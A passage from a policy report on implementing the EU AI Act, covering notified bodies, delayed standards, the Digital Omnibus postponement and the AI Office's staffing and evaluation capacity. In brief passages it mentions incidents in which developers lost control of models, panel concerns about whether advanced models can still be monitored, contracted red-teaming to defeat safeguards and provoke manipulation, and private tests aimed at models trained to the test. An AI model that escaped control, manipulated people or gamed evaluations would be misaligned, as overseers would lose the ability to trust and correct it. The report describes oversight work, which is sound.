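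Progress was slow over the following year. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 member states had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had appointed only one, announced their choice or drafted a law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

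Italy was the only large country among the nine. The German cabinet had approved a draft law in February, but both chambers of parliament still had to pass it. Spain had created an AI supervisory agency in 2023, but its notifying authority existed only in a draft law. The total has probably risen since June, because several bills were well advanced. Poland's lower house, for example, had passed one on 11 June.

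Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. In April 2026 the European Commission's list of single points of contact, the national offices that deal with the public and other governments, covered eight member states, three of them awaiting final adoption. It omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute considered complete two months later.

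*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, maintains that every member state did notify its market surveillance authorities. Such a large total presumably includes many offices that already inspected toys, lifts or medicines. Even if the commentary is right, the count does not show that certification could have started, because these authorities check products after sale and cannot designate a notified body.

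Sources also disagree about Denmark. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark as complete because a Danish law in force since August 2025 names the Agency for Digital Government as notifying authority. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article published on 6 August in the Danish newspaper B.T., reports that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law did not cover the transparency duties that had just begun to apply.

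Market surveillance authorities also assess police systems, in place of a notified body. A country that hadn't appointed such an authority would therefore have had nobody to assess facial recognition for its police, even if private certifiers were available.

### Accreditation is not designation

Some certifiers were ready before governments. On 10 March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first organisation accredited for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had approved it for all three kinds of biometric system in Annex III. Two weeks later BSI (2026), a British standards and certification group, announced a "temporary accreditation" from the same council for the same three kinds.

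DEKRA described itself as "now authorized" to carry out conformity assessments, which is more than accreditation allows. The Dutch council had confirmed DEKRA's competence, but only a notifying authority can designate a notified body. Neither company mentioned a designation in its announcement.

The process stalled in the Netherlands, for example, because the country had no authority in place to designate certifiers. DEKRA and BSI had passed the technical examination and would probably have to apply for designation there, since a certifier normally seeks accreditation in the country where it is based. In June 2026 the Netherlands had only a draft law, published in April, that would give ten sectoral authorities the job of designating certifiers.

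It is unclear how many bodies member states had designated under the Act by late 2026. The Commission's public register of notified bodies is the authoritative source, and company announcements are less reliable, as DEKRA's wording shows. At least two organisations had accreditation for biometric systems, which is some evidence of available expertise but doesn't establish that anyone could issue a valid certificate.

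The Commission was also still planning guidelines on the competences and designation of conformity assessment bodies, according to a copy of its plans posted on IPEX, a website through which EU parliaments exchange documents. National authorities were therefore still waiting for advice on how to designate these bodies, although they were already supposed to be doing so.

### The missing standards

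In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, to write standards for the high-risk rules by the end of April 2025. The request covered ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The organisations missed the deadline and approved EN 18286, on quality management, in June 2026, about 14 months late.

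Following an approved standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the standard is cited in the Official Journal. Lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus a few weeks after EN 18286 was approved, and they still gave the late availability of standards as a reason for postponing the rules. The Commission is not known to have cited any standard for the high-risk rules by early December 2026.

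Even if EN 18286 were cited, a facial recognition company that followed it would still need a notified body, because the standard covers only the company's quality management system. To use internal control instead, the company would need standards or common specifications for the product itself, covering matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. With EN 18286 alone, it would have no standard for showing that its software recognises faces accurately enough.

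Late standards therefore increase demand for notified bodies, because many biometric providers would probably choose internal control if they could. Internal control is cheaper and avoids the wait for an assessor.

Each assessment also takes more work without a standard, because the notified body has to decide what counts as sufficient evidence. Suppose the stadium software wrongly matches one spectator in 10,000. A standard could specify how to measure that rate, on whose faces and in what lighting, and perhaps how low it should be. Without one, the company and the notified body have to settle these questions themselves, and a notified body in another country might answer them differently.

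The Commission could have adopted common specifications instead. But these were also late, according to the Digital Omnibus, and officials would have faced the same technical questions as the standards committees.

The standards process raises concerns about transparency as well as speed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November for more transparency in how the standards organisations work. Her request relates to the concern about private rule-making that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised in 2021, since the public should be able to find out who writes the standards and what they argued for.

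### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission's November 2025 proposal linked the new dates to the standards. The Annex III rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available, and the Annex I rules twelve months after, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council dropped the link and made the final deadlines fixed dates.

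| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Designation of notified bodies | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before the rules applied | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
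| National sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking by generative AI systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement gave Annex III systems 16 more months and Annex I products 12 more. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, and they stop the Commission from bringing the rules forward at short notice. But they don't ensure that the standards will be ready. If the committees are late again, either the rules will apply without standards or lawmakers will have to postpone them a second time.

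The new dates also determine which systems are exempt from the rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply needs no conformity assessment until its design changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling more units of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. If the stadium company releases its software in November 2027, it could still be selling that version years later without a certificate, while a company that releases comparable software in January 2028 needs an assessment first.

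Systems intended for public authorities are the exception. Their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private employer's recruitment tool can therefore stay exempt indefinitely, but a welfare office's system for deciding who receives benefits is exempt only until that date.

### Was the delay justified?

Facial recognition companies would have found the old deadline nearly impossible to meet. In June 2026 they had no complete set of standards, and two-thirds of member states had not finished appointing their authorities. A company with a safe, accurate product could have lost access to the market because nobody was able to certify it. That would have punished providers for delays by governments and committees, and might have favoured competitors whose older products were exempt.

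The shortage of notified bodies doesn't explain the delay for the rest of Annex III. The provider of a CV-screening tool uses internal control, so it would not have needed an outside assessor in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus still postponed the provider's duties by the same 16 months, including those to manage risks, check training data for bias and allow for human oversight.

For those providers, the case for delay depends on standards and cost. According to the European Union's recitals, there was a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and keeping the old date could have raised costs significantly. A small firm that built its own testing procedure in 2026 might have had to rebuild it once a standard appeared. Without national authorities, it would also have had nobody to ask what the requirements meant and would not have known who would inspect it.

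The Act never made standards compulsory, and its requirements have been public since July 2024. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules. An applicant rejected by a biased tool in 2027 can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the AI Act will not have required the tool's provider to check for bias.

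The delay also benefits governments and companies that were late to prepare. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against member states that fail to appoint a market surveillance authority. These proceedings are slow, but they target the governments responsible. Moving the deadline took much of the pressure off those governments. In March, DEKRA had urged manufacturers to seek certification before August 2026, and any that took the advice paid early for certification that their competitors could postpone.

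Lawmakers could have postponed only the compulsory certificates and kept the original date for the requirements that providers check themselves. That would have dealt with the shortage of assessors while giving job applicants and borrowers some protection in 2026. But providers would have interpreted broad requirements in different ways, with few inspectors to correct them. On balance, the evidence supports the delay more clearly for biometric systems than for the much larger group of providers that assess themselves.

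### Shortcuts for existing assessors

For AI in regulated products, the Digital Omnibus tries to use notified bodies that already work under other laws. A body that certifies medical devices and also wants a designation under the AI Act can submit a single application and go through one combined assessment. If it works under several product laws, it needs to apply only once, and the AI designation covers all of them. The authority that designated it under the product law also handles the combined application, unless the member state has chosen another authority for the AI Act. A country that has been slow to appoint a notifying authority for AI may therefore already have one for this purpose.

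Article 28(8) offers the single application only where the relevant product law provides for it. Most of these laws are older than the AI Act, so legislators may have to amend them before bodies can use the single application. Until then, a body can reuse documents and certificates from its existing designation, but it must still go through a separate procedure.

Existing bodies have a temporary power to start sooner. A notified body for lifts or medical devices can assess the AI in those products without a designation under the AI Act if the authority that designated it has already checked its independence from providers, separation from the design of the systems, professional competence, and in-house expertise and staff.

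The recitals and the article differ on how long this power lasts. Recital 18 says it lasts "for 18 months from 27 July 2026", which would end in late January 2028. The rules for these products don't apply until 2 August 2028, so on that reading the power would end six months before any manufacturer was obliged to get an assessment. A manufacturer could still get one early, but a manufacturer that applied in the spring of 2028 would need a fully designated body.

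Article 43(3) sets no end date for the power. It requires existing bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028, which suggests that a body that applies on time may keep assessing products while it waits for a decision. This reading is probably the better one, because the article carries more legal weight than the recital. Even so, a manufacturer planning a launch in summer 2028 would want the Commission to confirm it, because a certificate would be worthless if the body had no power to issue it.

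### The medical device precedent

The EU had a similar experience with its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which set stricter requirements for notified bodies and made every existing body apply for a new designation. Bodies could apply from November 2017, but the first, BSI's British arm, was not designated until January 2019, 14 months later.

| Date | Progress under the Medical Device Regulation |
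|---|---|
| November 2017 | Certifiers can apply for designation |
| January 2019 | First notified body |
| May 2020 | Original start of the new rules, which the EU moved to May 2021 because of the pandemic |
| May 2021 | The rules begin to apply, with about 20 notified bodies |
| October 2022 | Manufacturers have submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates |
| January 2023 | 36 notified bodies |
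| March 2023 | The EU extends the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk |

By October 2022 the notified bodies had issued about one certificate for every four applications, and a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. More than 20,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and the Commission feared that hospitals would run short of devices. It blamed both manufacturers' poor preparation and the lack of notified bodies. The extension in 2023 prevented a shortage, but companies that had hurried to meet the original deadline gained nothing by it.

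Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects the AI Act to repeat this history. While lawmakers were still finishing the Digital Omnibus, it warned that 2 August 2028 would be too soon. It expected designation to begin only in early 2027, once the EU and the member states had adopted the necessary measures, leaving less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Late standards would make the assessments more complex, and Team-NB predicted bottlenecks towards the end and "a failed implementation" for medical devices.

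Team-NB's warning is right if authorities begin to accept applications in February 2027 and the process takes as long as it did under the Medical Device Regulation. The first designation would again take 14 months, so the first notified body could start work in April 2028. With 13 to 18 months for each certificate, the first would arrive between May and October 2029, nine to 14 months after the deadline.

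However, the final text weakens one of those assumptions. The temporary power in Article 43(3) lets a qualified medical device body assess AI before the body receives its new designation. A manufacturer that applied to such a body in February 2027 would have its certificate by August 2028 even if the process took 18 months, and one that applied in July 2027 would have it by the same date if the process took 13. Whether manufacturers can use this route depends on how many bodies have already passed the four checks, which Team-NB's members are best placed to know.

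The AI Act also creates a smaller backlog than the Medical Device Regulation did. That regulation forced manufacturers to recertify devices already in use, while the AI Act exempts products already on the market until their design changes significantly. The initial demand will come from new and redesigned devices. Much of the work overlaps with the medical assessment these devices need anyway, so the AI requirements should add less than a full 13 to 18 months.

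However, manufacturers revise software far more often than they redesign hip implants. The exemption could also discourage improvements, since a manufacturer might hold back a more accurate version of its tumour-detection program to avoid a new assessment. And the notified bodies don't yet know exactly what they'll have to check. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how to combine the AI Act with the product laws. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where a product law already offers equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply, which leaves manufacturers a year to adapt.

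Long queues are therefore more likely than a complete halt in certification. Team-NB has an interest in easier designation for its members, but it also represents the organisations that would have to do the work, and the earlier delays make its warning more credible. In November 2026, after the Digital Omnibus became law, experts at an industry conference were still asking for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

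The earlier deadline, for biometric systems, has attracted less attention but may be harder to meet. If assessment takes 13 to 18 months, companies would have to apply between June and early November 2026 to finish by 2 December 2027. Assessing face-matching software may well be quicker than assessing a medical device, since it involves no clinical trials. But biometric certifiers can't use the temporary power, because none have already been designated for this work under a product law. A company launching new facial recognition software in December 2027 needs either a member state to designate a suitable body early enough to finish the assessment, or a full set of standards that lets the company proceed without such a body.

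### The AI Office becomes a supervisor of AI systems

The Digital Omnibus also changed who supervises high-risk systems. Under the original Article 75, the AI Office could supervise a system only if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was built on. A corporate group could have avoided the AI Office's supervision by developing the model in one subsidiary and the system in another. The amended article also covers systems and models developed by different companies in the same group, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

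The AI Office supervises the system's provider, and it supervises the organisation using the system only if that organisation is the provider or part of the same group. If an unrelated bank uses a chatbot developer's recruitment tool, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the bank. A faulty ranking of applicants could therefore lead to two investigations, one into how the developer built the tool and one into how the bank used it.

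A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the rules can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. It can inspect business premises in the EU, order the company to give access to the system and explain it, and appoint independent experts and auditors. If it finds an infringement, it can order corrections and impose fines, and it can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply. A company can also offer commitments during an investigation, and the Office can make them binding instead of reaching a finding.

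These powers apply mainly once a system is on the market. Article 75(1e) makes the Office responsible for third-party conformity assessments, which is the closest the Act comes to putting the Commission in charge of a compulsory check before release. But notified bodies carry out the assessments, and the Commission can withdraw the task from a body that performs badly.

The article requires the Commission to delegate the work to notified bodies, although the drafting is slightly awkward. The Commission "shall entrust" the work to them, but the same sentence continues "in which case the notified body shall act on behalf of the Commission", which would fit better if delegation were optional. The word "shall" makes that reading unlikely, and the article does not describe how the Commission's own staff would conduct an assessment.

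In practice the task will almost always concern biometrics, the only area of Annex III where a third party is required. The AI Office does not supervise AI in medical devices or other Annex I products merely because the provider made the underlying model. For example, a developer might use its own general-purpose model to build a voice assistant that infers from customers' voices whether they are angry, and sell it to call centres. Because this is emotion recognition, the developer would apply to the Commission, which would pass the assessment to a notified body designated for emotion recognition. The developer would pay that body.

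The Commission has no power to designate a notified body for this purpose, so it depends on the member states to do so. If none of them has designated a body for emotion recognition by December 2027, the Commission will be responsible for an assessment that it can't assign to anyone. Its new role gives it a direct interest in the progress of national authorities, over which it has limited control.

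At its meeting on 17 September 2026, the AI Board discussed enforcement and the next steps in implementation, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), lists pre-market conformity assessment among the agenda items.

Because notified bodies carry out the assessments, the AI Office does not need to build its own biometric laboratory. It still has to manage the applications, judge whether the notified bodies do adequate work, and investigate systems after release. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the Office took on these duties. The Digital Omnibus requires adequate resources for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

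## 2024 to 2026: the AI Office builds its capacity to evaluate models

The AI Office has to take most of what providers write in their Model Reports on trust unless it can run tests itself, or at least tell a thorough test from a weak one. The Office opened in June 2024, two years before its enforcement powers began. By autumn 2026 it had about 40 people in its AI safety unit, a €9.08 million programme of outside contracts, and a panel of 60 scientific advisers.

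### Staff and budget

The Commission set up the AI Office with little new money. Early in 2024, according to Euronews, it told national diplomats that the Office would need about 100 staff, 20 of them transferred from within the Commission. It did not expect additional funding from the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget. Several governments, including those of Denmark, Finland and Sweden, wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff.

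By May the planned staff had grown to more than 140. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Office would have that many when it began work on 16 June, but it took up to two years to reach that number.

| Date | Staff | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | More than 140 | The whole Office, as planned |
| Early 2025 | About 85 | The whole Office, including about 30 people working on the AI Act |
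| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | The whole Office |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | The whole Office, including more than 40 people in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | 71 | The safety unit and the compliance unit together |
| September 2026 | About 40 | The safety unit |

The figures for early 2025 come from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was campaigning for a larger Office, and the mid-2025 figure comes from data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the June 2026 figures in answer to a Polish member of parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is more useful for judging tests of hacking than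 for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The September figure is from the New York Times, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In July, Stan had put the unit at 36. Whichever count is right, the unit did not grow much during the summer when enforcement began.

Only about half of the Office's 140 staff work in the two units most concerned with enforcing the Act. The other four units deal with matters such as robotics, innovation and AI in health, so the total overstates how many people can examine a model.

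Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 new posts across the safety and compliance units in 2027. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) mentions 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the same posts, in which case most of the new staff will start several months after the Office gained its powers. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes an earlier plan, from November 2025, for 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox.

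Even the 2027 posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the European Commission may postpone or stop recruitment, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Recital 29 of the Digital Omnibus leaves the amount of the Office's resources to the same budget negotiations. The Office therefore took on supervision of more AI systems in 2026 without knowing how many staff it would have.

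### Hiring specialists

The Commission is looking for people who can test models, study their internal workings, protect them from theft, or assess a particular danger such as loss of control. It is also looking for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, and must pass a selection test before being hired. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years.

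These conditions are standard for contract staff at the Commission, but they are awkward in a field with few specialists. The nationality rule excludes British and American researchers unless they also hold an EU passport. Under the six-year limit, someone who joins in 2027 and builds the Office's tests must leave that kind of post by 2033.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes the difficulties but also reports that two rounds of hiring brought in 27 technology specialists. The first member of the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. The Office can evidently attract good people, though it has done so slowly.

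The UK's AI Security Institute grew faster. In early 2025, Voss compared its staff of more than 150 with the roughly 30 people then implementing the AI Act in Brussels, and concluded that one country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. The comparison is imperfect because the UK institute studies and tests advanced AI and has no law to enforce, while the Office's 30 people also had to prepare guidance, help with the Code of Practice and get ready for investigations. This suggests that the gap in people available to test models was wider than five to one.

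The gap has probably narrowed since then, because the safety unit alone now has more people than the Office had working on the whole Act. The unit is still small for the task, since the UK institute's Zero Energy network took five months to build and covers only one of the four main risks.

### The €9 million tender

The Office is buying in some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for "technical assistance for AI safety", contracts to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total value as €9,080,000 across six lots. The post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the approximate value of individual lots.

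| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 and 6 | Sociotechnical risks, and a lot not tied to one risk | About €2.3 million together |

The first four lots match the Code's four main risks, so the Office should get its own experts on each. One of these risks is manipulation, on which outside evaluators have published very little.

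FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won Lot 1. It announced the award in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) on 2 February, six months before enforcement began. Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and SaferAI. Three subcontractors provide expertise in modelling threats, CBRN weapons and building tests. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it will try to get models to manipulate people.

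The work on Lot 1 lasts three years. The group will first hold workshops with the Office to describe how a model might contribute to an attack and to set thresholds for how much help would be too much. For a biological weapon, the specialists might divide an attacker's work into steps, identify the steps where amateurs usually fail, and design tests of whether a model helps them complete those steps. The group will also try to defeat models' safeguards, draw up standard procedures for reporting results, and brief the Commission on new models and incidents.

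The thresholds could be as valuable as the tests, because with thresholds of its own the Office could question a developer's decision to release a model even when the developer's framework is as vague as most of those SaferAI's researchers scored in 2025.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also requires contractors to develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Developers can't train a model to answer test questions they can't see. If a model scored very differently on the private test than on a similar published one, the Office would have a reason to ask whether the published result was reliable.

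These sums are modest. The €1.8 million for Lot 1 comes to €600,000 a year, shared among six organisations. If every lot runs for three years, the whole programme costs about €3 million a year. Running a finished test can be cheap. The UK institute's 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 in computing, based on the typical price per run. But specialists' time costs far more, and developers' progress can make a test obsolete within months.

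Some contractors also work with the companies that the Office supervises, as SecureBio does with Anthropic. This experience makes a contractor more useful, as does the contract SecureBio had already won to develop biological tests for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). But an organisation that writes a private test for the Commission and also evaluates models for a developer needs to keep the two jobs strictly separate, or the test may not stay private.

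### Sixty scientific advisers

Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. The Commission published the detailed rules in March 2025 and invited applications that June in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Applications closed on 14 September. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members more than eight months later, on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

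By then, the duties on general-purpose models had applied for ten months. When the UK institute published its results on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the EU had no panel to warn the Office about the model. The delay did less harm than it would have a few months later, because the Office could not yet have ordered an evaluation.

The Commission selected members for their expertise in subjects such as capability tests, cyber offence and the measurement of training computation. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that every member state and associated country in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) or European Economic Area (EEA) must have at least one expert, that no country may have more than three, and that at least 80% of the experts must come from these countries. Among equally qualified candidates, the Commission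 preferred those of the under-represented gender.

On the European Commission's published list, ten of the panel's 60 members come from elsewhere, including Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. The panel gives the Office access to some specialists it could not hire as contract staff. Two members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped write the Code's chapter on systemic risk, so they know what it was meant to say, but they may find its weaknesses harder to see than a newcomer would.

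Most panel members work in academia. All serve in a personal capacity for a renewable two-year term and must publish their interests. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term. This is stricter than the rule for independent experts under Article 92, whom the Commission may appoint despite such a contract.

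The panel first met shortly before enforcement began in August, and later chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. They then suggested questions for the Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic.

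At the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on each of the main risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then, the Office had held its enforcement powers for almost four months. The panel had helped in an emergency, but it had not yet produced the methods the Office would need for routine checks.

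### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest formal power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a particular model. It can issue one if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. On the second ground, the panel can flag a capable model trained with less computation than the Act's threshold.

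Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, and several panel members see evidence that it is as good at hacking as much larger models. They may want the developer's test results before going further. A rapporteur, the member leading the work, can ask the Commission to request the results if at least a third of the panel agrees, which means 20 members when all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office may grant or refuse the panel's request.

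An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that is at least 31 votes, however many attend the meeting. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel sends it through a secure channel that the Office must provide.

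After an alert, the Office can demand information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures, and the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk. None of these steps is automatic. An alert doesn't stop anyone from using the model, but it pressures the Commission to act, because the Commission would later have to explain why it ignored a warning from a majority of its own experts.

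The required majority protects companies from an alert based on the worries of a few members, and it gives an alert more weight. It could also slow the panel down. Members have other jobs and specialise in different subjects, so the handful who understand biological risk must persuade many who don't. The panel also depends on the Office to obtain confidential evidence, so an alert is more likely to concern a model that outsiders can already examine than one that a developer has not yet released.

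### A scientific adviser and a network

The AI Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. According to the European Commission, Abate supports its scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation as well as innovation and adoption. Abate is also listed as a member of the panel. The two roles could conflict if the panel sent the Office an alert, since Abate might help write the alert and then advise on how to respond to it. The conflict is minor on a panel of 60, and Abate could deal with it by taking no part in the vote.

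The Office keeps in contact with a wider group of specialists through its Network of Evaluators. It drew the members from participants in its workshops, so membership shows only an interest in the subject. Membership is not accreditation, and a provider could not use it to prove that an evaluator was qualified under the Code.

The Office has mainly consulted such specialists through workshops. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a report on one of them. In November 2026 the Commission invited experts to another, on "embedded evaluations". The term presumably refers to evaluations by people who work inside a developer for a time, as METR did at Anthropic. If so, the Office is interested in deeper access than evaluators usually get in the days before a release.

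### How many people would be enough?

Three estimates of how many staff the AI Office needs differ in scope. Voss wanted more than 200 people to implement the rules on AI. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's chapter on systemic risk recommended 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

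Voss argued mainly from a comparison with the UK and from European businesses' dependence on models they cannot check themselves. The Code's drafters were considering the 5 to 15 providers they expected at first and the hundreds of models that might later pass the computation threshold. Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph agrees that the Office has too few people, and points out that the Commission's Digital Services Act team started with more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

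METR's work at Anthropic offers a rough way to test these figures. It took the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's time. Suppose the Office wanted to examine every major new model that carefully:

staff needed = models per year × 27.5 weeks ÷ 44 working weeks per person

If ten providers each released two major models a year, the Office would need between 12 and 13 people for these reviews. The safety unit could manage that, although it would also have to build tests, supervise contractors, follow up incidents and advise on cases. With 200 models a year, the Office would need 125 people for the reviews alone. The drafters' figure of 100 people for the safety unit therefore looks reasonable if the number of models grows well beyond those of the first few providers but the Commission keeps the rules focused on the most advanced models.

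The Office does not have to examine every model so closely. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, but the possibility of an audit affects how people fill in the rest. Occasional thorough checks could work similarly if providers believed the Office could find a serious error. It would need enough specialists to examine any of the main risks at short notice, and enough lawyers to defend its findings in court.

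Virkkunen came closest to giving a Commission reply when she answered the Polish member of parliament, who had asked about the EU's technical capacity to enforce the rules. She pointed to existing staff, support from the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), and the powers due to begin in August. If the Commission fills all 40 posts planned for 2027 and nobody leaves, the safety and compliance units will together have about 111 people. That would be a substantial increase, but little more than half of the 200 people the Code's drafters wanted for the Act as a whole.

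Outside pressure has continued since enforcement began. In November 2026, Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, arguing that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example by checking how much computation a company used and whether its evaluation results are correct (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This is a better goal than a particular headcount, because an Office with 200 staff could still spend most of its time reading reports it couldn't check.

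### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask a developer for access to a model but could not demand it. This weakness became clear in the spring, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The UK institute had tested the model's hacking ability by April. Pisonero Hernández reported in June that Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

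ENISA supports the part of the Commission that includes the AI Office, so its findings could have been useful to the Office. But as a cybersecurity agency, ENISA is mainly interested in how a model affects the defence of European networks. It is not responsible for judging whether the provider has met its duties under the AI Act, and even a generous offer to ENISA would not have given the Office's safety unit what it needed to examine loss of control or biological risk.

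Restricted release also makes the Model Report a less reliable source of information. If a developer shares a model only with chosen organisations outside the EU, it can argue that the model is not yet on the EU market and that no report is due. European hospitals and power companies could still suffer if someone stole or misused the model.

Voluntary access can work well, as the UK institute's tests before release show. Developers benefit because the institute's specialists can find weaknesses that the developers' own staff have missed. An authority with few testers has less to offer, so the AI Office's shortage of specialists probably made voluntary access harder to obtain as well as harder to use.

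But a developer that grants access voluntarily also chooses which authority gets it, when, and on what conditions, and it can refuse when it expects an embarrassing result. Virkkunen told the Polish member that once the Office's full powers took effect in August, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory". Anthropic's offer to ENISA would then no longer determine which EU officials could examine one of its models, though the Office would still need people able to examine it.

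## August 2026: the Commission's powers to evaluate models and impose fines

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, require changes and fine their providers. It had adopted the implementing regulation containing the detailed procedure only 13 days earlier, on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the rules, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

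A hypothetical case shows how the powers work together. In October 2026, a developer that has signed the Code releases a model with systemic risk and rates its hacking ability as modest in the Model Report. In November, a security company publishes tests in which the model breaks into well-defended networks, and the AI Office starts to doubt the report.

### From doubt to a formal request

The Office would probably start by talking to the developer. Since 2025, the European Commission has held technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that the Office still prefers to begin this way and may use its formal powers if a dialogue doesn't settle its concerns. In this case, the Office might ask how many attempts the developer gave the model and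 which hacking tools the model could use.

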